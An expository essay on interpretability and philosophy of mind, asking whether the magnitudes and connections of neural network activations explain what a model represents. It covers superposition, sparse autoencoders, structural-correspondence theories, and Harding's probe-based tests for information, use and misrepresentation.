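# Whether the Strength and Connections of Neural Activations Explain What a Model Represents

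## What activations and connections measure, and what content is

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, such as image classifiers and language models. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and a researcher with access to the network can record all of those numbers. Researchers also describe parts of a network by what they stand for, such as a unit that detects curves, or a pattern of numbers that represents a city or the truth of a sentence. These descriptions attribute content to the network. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of mind have not settled whether the recorded numbers can explain that content.

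*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit whose number is high for pictures of dogs. The unit is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. The team looked at the photographs for which the unit's number was highest, and also generated an image from scratch by adjusting it to push that number up. From both, they concluded that the unit detects dog heads, whichever way the head faces. But a picture of a dog nearly always shows fur, and fur has a typical texture, so the unit could represent dogs, fur or a texture. Olah and colleagues remarked that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector", and that a fur detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated while differing in an important way.

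### Activations and weights

A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. In a plain network, each unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input. Activity in one unit pushes a unit in the next layer up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative.

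Suppose that two hidden units (units between the input and the output) feed a single output. For one photograph, unit A has an activation of 4.0 and unit B has an activation of 0.5. The weight from A to the output is 0.1 and the weight from B is 2.0. A contributes 4.0 × 0.1 = 0.4, B contributes 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0, and the output is 1.4. Unit A is eight times as active as B but contributes less than half as much. We can't tell from these numbers what either unit stands for, because the arithmetic would be the same whether A responded to fur and B to snouts, or A to grass and B to collars.

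Researchers usually collect a layer's activations into a list called the activation vector, here (4.0, 0.5), and treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. "Magnitude" can then mean several things. One is the norm, which is the length of the arrow, or the square root of the sum of the squares. Here it is √(16 + 0.25), or about 4.03, almost all of it due to A. Another is variance, the average squared distance of an activation from its own mean over a set of inputs. If a second photograph produces the vector (4.0, 2.5), unit A's variance over the two photographs is zero because its activation is unchanged. Unit B has a mean of 1.5 and lies 1.0 away from it both times, so its variance is 1.0, and B accounts for all of the layer's variance. B also accounts for the whole rise in the output, from 1.4 to 5.4. B therefore ranks first by variance, even though A has the larger activation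 for both photographs.

"Connectivity" is ambiguous too. It can refer to the weights, or to measured influence, meaning how much a later number changes when a researcher alters an earlier one. Suppose the output has a threshold of 3.0, which it subtracts from the incoming sum before applying a ReLU. On the first photograph, the sum of 1.4 is below the threshold, so the output is zero, and setting B to zero changes nothing even though B's weight is large. On the second photograph, the output is 2.4, and setting B to zero reduces it to zero. The weight is therefore fixed, while the influence depends on the input and on the other activations in the layer.

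### Directions and superposition

Single units are often poor objects of study. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle element common to all three. Researchers call such units polysemantic and usually study directions instead, which are fixed combinations of units. To find how strongly a direction is active, they multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of the activation vector and add the results (a projection). For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the vector (4.0, 0.5), this gives 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8. A single unit is a direction with one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

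The claim that directions are the right units of analysis is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form given by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, its strong version holds that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each α is the strength of that feature for the input at hand. The weak version says that this works for some concepts only. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and a good deal of evidence against the strong one, including networks that spread what they encode over several interacting subspaces.

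Rotation alone can make units polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two features, each aligned with its own unit, and rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Both units then respond to both features, though the features remain at right angles. The individual activations change, but the layer as a whole carries exactly the same information, because reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement. How much this matters depends on whether the layer's computation singles out individual units. A ReLU does, because it acts on each unit separately, but no operation singles them out in the main channel that connects the layers of a language model.

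The more interesting reason is superposition, in which a layer has more features than units. The smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through puts two features into one unit that has no ReLU of its own. The features are two properties of the input that occur independently, each with a small probability p. The unit's activation is +1 if only the first property is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A later ReLU can recover the first property by keeping the positive part of the activation, and the second by flipping the sign first. This fails only when both properties are present, because they cancel and the activation is 0, just as when neither is present. If p is 0.01, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the readout accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each property. A linear readout of the same unit accounts for at most 50 per cent, however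 rare the properties are. So a low score from a linear probe (a classifier that predicts a property from activations) does not show that the activations lack information about the property.

Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to pass five input properties through two units and then reconstruct them. When the properties were frequently present, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, since a readout along one direction also picks up a bit of its neighbours. Large layers have plenty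 of room for such arrangements, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units.

Researchers choose the input properties in these toy models, so they know from the start which property each direction represents. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so researchers often look for candidate features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that maps activation vectors from the model under study to a much wider layer and is trained to rebuild the originals from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also activity in the wide layer, which keeps all but a few of that layer's units off for any given input. Each unit has its own direction in the original model's activation space, and the rebuilt vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its unit's activation. According to *When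 the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), the largest sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained for its 2024 work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million such units. Researchers treat each unit as a feature and label it in words, usually with the help of another language model. They commonly measure success by the share of the variance in the original activations that the rebuilt ones capture, but a high share is weak evidence that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them captured around 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

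### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. There, a vehicle is an internal item such as a unit, a direction or a pattern of activity. Its function is to carry content, and it interacts causally with other vehicles to produce the output. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents, which may be an object, a property, a relation or a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

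One content can have different vehicles in different places. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its input area and car windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the car signal is spread over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. If both descriptions are right, the same content has a different vehicle in each layer. In the puzzle about the dog unit, by contrast, we know the vehicle but have three candidates for its content.

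Researchers use the word "feature" both for items inside a network and for what those items represent, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A philosopher's forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two of the founding papers. Olah and colleagues mostly use the word for items inside the network, connected by weights, but they also write of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use it for what is represented, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also call curve detectors a feature. Their preferred definition mixes the two uses. Its heading is "Neurons in Sufficiently Large Models", which are internal items, but its text defines features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

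More recent definitions place features inside the network but differ on whether a feature must have content by definition. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a certain concept and causally affects it. On this definition, nothing counts as a feature until someone has paired it with a concept. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a subspace (a direction is the one-dimensional case) and treat its meaning as a further empirical question. Their definition is better for asking whether measurements explain content because it doesn't assume the answer. From here on, "feature" therefore means only the internal item, which can be a unit, a direction or a sparse autoencoder unit. "Property" means what a feature may stand for, and "label" means the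 words someone attaches to the feature.

Suppose that the dog unit fires on a photograph of a fur coat. The network has made a mistake if the unit's content is *dog*, but not if it is *fur*. The activation and every weight in the network are the same on either reading. Williams and colleagues describe the general problem as the search for a theory of content, an account of what makes a representation stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. Such a theory would have to pick out one reading of the dog unit or explain why there is no fact of the matter.

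### What is active, what influences what, and what it is about

Three questions about the dog unit are easy to confuse. The first is how active it is on a given picture, which we measure by recording its activation. The second is what influences it and what it influences, which we study by inspecting the weights or by changing an activation and watching the output. The third is what its activity is about. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) draws a related distinction between semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations.

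Joshi and colleagues use language models' refusal of harmful requests to show how quickly researchers move from one question to another. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, because earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. If replacing the activations changes the model's refusals, that is better evidence. It establishes an influence under the conditions tested, but doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. Similarly, if setting the dog unit to zero lowers the network's score for "dog", we learn that the unit matters to the score, but a fur detector would matter to the score as well.

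The measurements are still relevant to content. In the dog case, the weights are evidence against the crudest reading, that the units merely detect fur, because a fur detector wouldn't need the wiring that Olah and colleagues found. They traced two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other before later units combine them. They point out that the network could have done something much simpler and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. But the argument assumes that certain earlier units stand for eyes, fur and snouts. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the weights become meaningful once you understand what the connected features are. So the wiring helps settle what one unit represents by relying on what other units represent, and it isn't obvious where that reliance ends.

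There are three main views of how far activations and connections explain what a model represents. The first is that relations inside the network fix content, so a complete enough map of similarities and connections would need no labels from outside. The second is that content depends on what information a feature carries about the world, how the rest of the network uses it, and what task people trained the network to do. The third is that content is the investigator's description, a useful summary of the numbers, and that there is no further fact about what the network represents. These views differ on what the size of an activation shows, what connections show, where the labels of features come from, and whether interventions can single out one content.

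## The view that relations inside the network fix content

On the first view, a state represents dogs because of its place among the other states, close to the one for cats and far from the one for trucks. All states get their content this way, so on this view it is no defect that the dog unit's wiring helps settle its content only if we know what other units represent.

### Places, resemblances and narrow content

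One version is the philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, whose simplest examples come from the senses. The human taste system has four output channels, so a taste is a point in a four-dimensional space, and the distances between points represent how similar the tastes are. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses his similar sketch for faces, in which each face has its own region in a space whose dimensions are characteristics such as nose width. The sketch has three dimensions, though Churchland thought people probably use at least twenty. The activation space of a network layer is also a state space.

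In favour of this view, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, why they recognise a word faster after a related word, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others. The view also suggests how a network can work without rules or symbols. Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* that, for Churchland, the relations between a trained network's states mirror relations in the task, and the processing is sensitive to them, so the network's behaviour suits the task.

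O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, developed a related approach, on which a set of vehicles represents a domain partly by resembling its structure. The domain therefore matters as well as the network. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines the resemblance as a relation-preserving map, which pairs vehicles with outside things so that the pattern of relations among the vehicles preserves the pattern among the things. The relations among the vehicles can be of a different kind from those among the things. For example, some cells in a rat's hippocampus are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. If two places are next to each other, their cells have strong excitatory connections, so strength of connection in the brain corresponds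 to nearness on the ground. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network while the rat stands still and use the connections to find a short path to a goal.

Narrow representationalism holds that conscious systems have contents that determine what their experience is like, and that the state of the brain alone fixes those contents. Two brains that match molecule for molecule would therefore have the same contents. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) takes this position from the philosopher David Chalmers. The brain state of someone who sees a red square can't equally be an experience of a green triangle, whereas one program can decode a string of bits as a picture and another can decode the same string as a sound file. Something inside the brain must therefore exclude the other readings, and Lässig hypothesizes that the relations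 between states do so. However, the argument starts from conscious experience, so it gives no reason to expect unambiguous content in a system that isn't conscious.

### What makes two spaces the same?

In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to state-space semantics, which holds that two concepts are similar because they have similar positions in the same space. They argued that the theory must explain when two people, or two networks, have the same space. The spaces must at least have the same dimensions. But the dimensions have meanings, such as *width of nose*, so we need to know when two dimensions mean the same thing, and the theory was supposed to replace or explain sameness of meaning.

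In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, two people have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space then has a dimension that the second's lacks. According to Fodor and Lepore, the theory does not determine how similar the two concepts are, because it defines similarity only for concepts with positions on the same dimensions.

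They also asked where the dimensions get their content. If each dimension gets its content from its place in a further space, the result is a regress. Churchland, as they read him, came to accept that the dimensions get their content from causal relations to the world. But if red things can give the *red* dimension its content by causing activity in it, dogs could presumably do the same for the representation of dogs, and we wouldn't need the space to explain content. This seems to me the harder of the two problems, because a better way of comparing spaces wouldn't solve it.

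Laakso and Cottrell's reply to the problem about sameness was to stop comparing dimensions. If proximity is what captures content, then points in two spaces represent the same thing when they stand in the same distance relations to the other points, whatever the axes mean and however many there are. Suppose that one network produces activation vectors for *dog*, *cat* and *truck* at these distances:

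| | dog | cat | truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| truck | 5 | 5 | 0 |

This is a distance matrix. If it recorded similarities instead, it would be called a similarity matrix. Half of it is redundant, so we can write it as the list (1, 5, 5). A second network, with different units and perhaps more of them, has the list (2, 10, 10). Each entry in the second list is twice the corresponding entry in the first, so the correlation between the lists is exactly 1. We can say that the networks share a structure even though no unit in one matches any unit in the other.

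With three items, though, a perfect correlation is easy to get. A third network with the list (4, 5, 5) also correlates perfectly with the first, because adding a constant or changing the scale doesn't affect correlation. In that network, the dog is almost as far from the cat as from the truck. The test becomes demanding only with many items, because m items have m(m − 1)/2 distances, which have to rise and fall together in both networks.

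### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell applied this measure to small networks trained to sort light spectra into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, they reduced each of 627 readings from colour samples to 12 numbers. They then wrote the readings in four codes, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. The "real" code scaled the 12 numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The binary code turned each number into eight bits, and the Gaussian code spread it over five input units. The sequential code replaced the spectrum with the reading's position in the list, written as three digits from 001 to 627. Position still carried some information about colour because the list was ordered by colour.

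For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. They recorded the hidden activations for every reading and measured the distance between every pair of readings, 196,251 distances per network. The distances in networks with the same code correlated above 0.87. Those in networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes correlated above 0.8 with one another, and somewhat less with those in the sequential networks.

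A second experiment used only the real and sequential codes and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that used the same code had a mean correlation of 0.934. The correlation between input distances and hidden distances averaged only 0.232 for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the networks hadn't simply reproduced the layout of their inputs.

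Networks with different numbers of units can have nearly the same relational structure, and researchers can measure this without interpreting any single axis. The evidence that different "species", meaning networks with different input encodings, share this structure is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 before training, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The real and sequential inputs were almost uncorrelated, so they are the better test, but the hidden layers of those networks correlated at only about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely cause. All the networks also learned the same five colour names, and that alone could lead them to put readings of one colour close together.

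Townsend extended the method to a wider range of networks and found that those trained on colour developed consistent structures, which matched human judgements of colour. But in networks trained to recognise faces, the relations between the same categories could vary from one network to another and didn't always match intuitive ideas of which faces are alike.

Neuroscientists faced the problem of matching units when they compared brains with computational models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, addressed it with a similar method. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, builds a distance matrix for each, and compares the matrices, without having to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which cell or recording channel. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the matrix leaves out what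 individual neurons do. Two systems can therefore have similar matrices without working in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that incorrect inferences about mechanism could be why comparisons of primate vision with deep networks have led to contradictory findings.

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's result a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answered a different challenge, because the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties that a concept's owner takes things to have. Even a perfect method for matching regions of two neural spaces wouldn't show that the matching regions have the same content, and they wanted an argument for that. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* also concludes that the measurements can't help Churchland with cases like Nebraska, where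 people's different histories have given them different background beliefs.

Laakso and Cottrell's argument for the further step, from shared structure to shared content, relies on the theory itself. If a state's content consists in its distances from other states, then measuring those distances measures its content. But someone who doubts the theory can conclude from the colour networks only that their structures agree. We therefore need an independent reason to think that a structure has one content rather than another.

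### The same distances with other contents

A violin and a viola are much alike, and a hammer is unlike either, so distances of 1, 5 and 5 fit *violin*, *viola* and *hammer* as well as they fit *dog*, *cat* and *truck*. They also fit *cat*, *dog* and *truck*, because swapping the first two items changes none of the distances.

This was not a problem for Laakso and Cottrell because they knew which reading had produced each point and used that knowledge to pair the points of one network with those of another. They state this assumption openly. But the link between a point and the stimulus that caused it is not a relation inside the network. Without that link, we cannot tell from the distances that a given point is the response to a red sample, or even that the network deals with colours.

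The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had held that we know only the structure of the physical world. To apply his argument to a network, suppose we pair each of its states, in any order, with one member of another collection of the same size, such as the books in a library. We can then call two books "close" if and only if their paired states are close. The books now have the same structure as the network's states, because we defined the relation to match. We can do the same for distances, or for any other relation among the states. So if structure alone fixed content, and any relation on the world's side could count, the network would represent the library as well as it represents anything else of the right size. Williams concludes that a theory of representation that appealed only to structural correspondence would turn any structure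 into a representation, with radically indeterminate content.

One reply is that richer structures fit fewer domains. If a wolf is added to the first network, at a distance of 0.5 from the dog, 1.2 from the cat and 5 from the truck, the dog and cat are no longer interchangeable, because the wolf is nearer to the dog. The musical reading then needs a fourth object whose distances from the other three match the wolf's, and there may not be one. Real networks have thousands of such constraints.

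Lässig quantifies this ambiguity as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we have the representation R. If the cat's point could equally well represent *dog*, *cat*, *violin* or *viola*, its ambiguity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The ambiguity falls to zero if the wolf's point rules out swapping dog and cat, and no instrument is related to violin and viola as the wolf is to dog and cat. Lässig's experiment with digit classifiers follows this pattern. Under one training method, matching by structure was at chance with two output units and perfect with ten.

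This is a good reply to the violin example, but not to Newman. His construction works for a structure of any size, because the relation among the books becomes richer along with the network. To block it, we have to count only some relations in the world, such as real similarity between colours or real distance between cities. This restriction is reasonable, but we can't derive it from the network. The low entropy in the wolf example likewise depends on the list of candidates. When the entropy is zero, we know which item on the list fits best, but we still need a reason for choosing that list.

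The other reply is that only relations the system exploits count. Most defenders of structural representation already accept some such condition, and Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides it into two tests. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to depend on the internal relation. For example, the hues of neurons might happen to mirror something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the hues don't represent anything.

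The second test is success relevance, which requires the system's success to depend on how well the internal structure matches the outside one. By chance, distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The brain might even use those activation distances, so the correspondence would pass the first test. But it would fail the second, because the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog succeeds at anything. The correspondence with our library also fails the second test, unless the network's task is related to the books.

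Together, the two tests deal with Newman's argument much better than richness does, but using them means giving up the claim that internal relations are enough to fix content. A researcher could check causal sensitivity from inside the network, but success depends on the system's surroundings and on its task function, the job that people trained it or evolution selected it to do. Narrow representationalists can't accept this dependence. It fits more easily with O'Brien and Opie's approach, which already included a domain outside the network.

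### Structural correspondence in language models

Many language models are trained only on text, and take in and produce only text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't learn what words mean. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns the statistics of the messages well enough to answer them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to represent one when the word appears in a message. Structural correspondence seems to offer a solution, since a structure can mirror coconuts, colours or cities without any contact with them.

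Williams finds plenty of evidence of correspondence. Abdou's team compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colour and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which the activation for an event lay between those for earlier and later events. But neither finding passes the tests by itself. People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words may mirror the colours. A model could instead exploit a correspondence with those statistics, and the match with the colours would be a side effect.

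On causal sensitivity, Williams cites work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, who gave language models an example pairing France with Paris and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector to the activations, and the likely output changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector on other prompts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams speculates that the model computes the offset from France to Paris and applies it to Poland. If that is right, at least one relation between activation vectors affects the output, whereas the hue of neurons does not. But this wouldn't show that models are sensitive to distances between vectors in general.

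Success relevance is harder to establish. Williams proposes an experiment that adjusts a layer's geometry, once to fit the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and once to fit the statistics of the words. The relations and the statistics differ for a country like Australia, whose name probably occurs more often with Sydney than with its capital. If the model relies on a correspondence with the real relations, the first adjustment should improve its performance more.

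Yida Chen's team came closest to this in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that fitted the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams has two reservations. The team tested only the match with real geography and not the match with word statistics, so we can't compare the two. They also scored the answers against the facts, although both models had learned only to predict text, a task that rewards the probable word even when it is false.

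Williams concludes that structural correspondences alone do not give a language model content about the world, but that training only on text does not rule out such content in principle. A model might predict text using an internal structure whose role is to match real geography, or it might go straight from one set of word statistics to another. Which of these happens, and for which parts of the world, is still an empirical question. Answering it requires a standard of success, which differs between a model trained only to predict text and one also trained to give true answers.

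## The view that content depends on information, use and task

The second view is that what a network represents depends partly on its surroundings and its task. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding turns this idea into tests that researchers could run on a language model.

In Harding's setup, a task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A researcher splits the system at a chosen layer. The upstream part turns an input s, such as a sentence, into an activation vector h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The vehicle is the pattern of activations h(D), the collection of vectors that the task's inputs produce. The pattern represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if a vector in the pattern could misrepresent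 Z for some input. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for theories of content and doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient.

One of her examples is an imagined mistake by BERT, a language model that researchers have trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", which is grammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb, as in "he waltzes beautifully". To check this, we need to know what it would take for BERT to represent parts of speech at all, and then to misrepresent this one.

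### Measuring information with a probe

Suppose that the words we care about are nouns half of the time and verbs the other half. Before we look at any activations, our uncertainty about a word's part of speech, the entropy H(Z), is 1 bit. As in Lässig's measure of ambiguity, the conditional entropy H(Z|h) is what remains once we know the activation vector. The information that the activations carry about Z is the difference:

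I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

Activation vectors have hundreds of entries, so researchers can't list the true probability of *noun* for each vector and compute H(Z|h) directly. Instead, they train a probe to assign a probability to each part of speech, given a vector. They score the probe by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Suppose 90 per cent of the words that produce a certain vector are nouns. The remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A probe that assigns *noun* a probability of 0.9 for this vector has the same expected loss, while one that assigns 0.6 has an expected loss of about 0.80 bits.

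No probe can get below 0.47. The expected loss equals the remaining entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Averaged over all the vectors, the expected loss is therefore an upper bound on H(Z|h), which gives

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss.

If a probe has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 of the possible 1 bit. But a high loss doesn't show that the activations carry little information, because the probe may be the wrong kind of decoder, such as a linear readout of two features that share a unit.

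A very powerful probe causes the opposite problem. Activations preserve most of the input, so a large enough probe could learn to identify parts of speech itself, much as it could from the raw sentence. John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested checking for this with a control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label. If a probe of the same design can learn these labels, it has enough capacity to memorise, and its success with real parts of speech is weaker evidence about the network.

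### Information that the network doesn't use

Even a modest probe that passes this check shows only that the activations contain the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between a representation's formation (the step from input to activations) and its use (the step from activations to output). A probe tests the first step. It is separate from the network, whose later layers need not process the activations in a similar way.

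Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this gap in actual models. He compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions given post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants. One test used true and false statements, with and without negation. Linear probes could tell true from false with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this distinction until they were post-trained.

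In another test, the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' answers often leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the answers for all the texts in the same way. Post-training made these judgements worse on average.

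Any finding about whether a model uses information is relative to a task. These results show that models failed to use the information when answering Laubrock's questions. A base model might still use information about truth to predict the next word, for example when a text goes on to correct a false claim.

### Taking information away and putting it right

Harding's counterfactual test for use is the "ablate" intervention, which reduces the information that h(s) carries about Z and leaves everything else in h(s) unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the system was using that information. Her test for misrepresentation is the "correct" intervention, which moves h(s) towards the true value of Z. If the output then gets better, h(s) had been misrepresenting Z.

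Both tests require knowing how the downstream layers decode information about Z, which nobody knows. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins. She considers every successful probe that is a plausible model of how the later layers might decode Z, for instance every one that is linear and no larger than necessary. The conditions must hold for all of these probes, because the downstream layers might decode Z in any way that the intervention left possible. In practice, researchers would train several probes and treat them as a sample. In the table, g is such a probe, a(h) is the vector after the intervention, and p is the true distribution over the values of Z.

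| Intervention | Probes for Z | Probes for every other property Y | Output if the hypothesis is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ablate | become less certain: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) | give nearly the same predictions as before | gets worse |
| correct | move towards the truth: KL(p‖g(a(h))) < KL(p‖g(h)) | give nearly the same predictions as before | gets better |

To test whether BERT uses parts of speech, we would start with a sentence that it correctly classifies as grammatical, such as "Anna admired the waltzes". Suppose the probes give *noun* a probability of 0.95, so that their entropy is 0.29 bits. We change the vector until they give 0.5, which raises the entropy to 1 bit, and check that the outputs of probes for tense, number and sentence structure have barely changed. If BERT now gives a much lower probability that the sentence is grammatical, this is evidence that it uses parts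 of speech.

The intervention has to make the output worse in a way that fits the hypothesis. If a model is using the number of a sentence's subject, it might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the intervention, and 50 per cent each afterwards. If it switched to "was", its performance might be just as bad, but that would be no evidence about number, and Harding would suspect that the intervention had disturbed some other property.

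For the original mistake, suppose the probes give *noun* a probability of 0.2 at "waltzes". The word is certainly a noun, so the divergence from the truth is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. We move the vector until the probes give 0.9, which reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits, and again check the probes for other properties. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the researcher's explanation is right for this layer. If that probability stays the same, or if the probes had already given *noun* a high probability, the explanation is wrong for this layer and we have to examine another layer or look for another cause.

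Misrepresenting a part of speech is different from failing to represent it. If no probe could predict parts of speech from the layer, BERT's mistake about John would just be due to missing information. BERT misrepresents "waltzes" only if the layer carries information about parts of speech in general, but the later layers treat its vector for this sentence as a verb's.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts Harding's criteria but changes the test for misrepresentation. The experimenter takes information about Z from the activations for one input, inserts it into the activations for another, and sees whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property. This test is easier to run because it needs no probe to define the change. But Harding points out that swaps between inputs assume that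 the borrowed vector represents its own input correctly, which is part of what we wanted to find out. The swaps also show that an experimenter can cause an error, whereas the question about "waltzes" was whether BERT had made one unaided.

### Null-space projection and confounding properties

Iterative null-space projection, a well-known method for removing information, shows how hard it is to avoid changing other properties. Researchers train a linear probe for Z and project each activation vector onto the probe's null space, which removes the part the probe responds to. They repeat this with new probes trained on what remains, until linear probes can no longer predict Z. If the model then does worse at its task, they conclude that it was using Z.

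Harding objects that the method can remove information about other properties at the same time. Suppose a layer with two units produces the vector (3, 2) for "waltzes". A probe for *noun* reads the direction (1, 0), so its reading is 3. A probe for *plural* reads the direction (0.6, 0.8), so its reading is 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4. To remove *noun*, we set the first entry to zero. The vector becomes (0, 2), and the *plural* reading falls from 3.4 to 1.6. If BERT then judges sentences less accurately, it may be because it needed the information about which words were nouns, or because it needed the information about which were plural to check that verbs agree with them.

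This can happen even if the two properties are uncorrelated in the language, because their directions in the layer can still overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions. Williams and colleagues cite the objection as an example of a philosophical theory of content improving an experimental method, since researchers can use the theory to identify which alternative contents an experiment has to rule out.

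The method can also remove too little, since non-linear probes can sometimes still predict Z after the projection, and downstream layers might too. Harding still thinks the method gives coarse evidence of use, but she suggests a more careful alternative. It makes many small adjustments to h(s) that move the outputs of the probes for Z towards the values we want, with a penalty for changing the outputs of probes for other properties. This protects only the properties for which we have probes. If two properties are so closely correlated in training that we can't change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

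### Why use needs a task or a history

Even if a layer passes the tests for information and use, we can still interpret its vectors so that BERT made no mistake. BERT's vector for "waltzes" resembles its vectors for verbs, so perhaps the content of such vectors is *verb, or "waltzes" after "danced"*. This property fits the activations better than *verb* does, so a probe for it would have a lower loss, and the downstream layers would process the vectors in the same way whichever content we assigned to them. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In a standard example, a cow on a dark night triggers someone's concept of a horse. If the concept means whatever triggers it, then it means *horse or cow at night*, and the person made no mistake.

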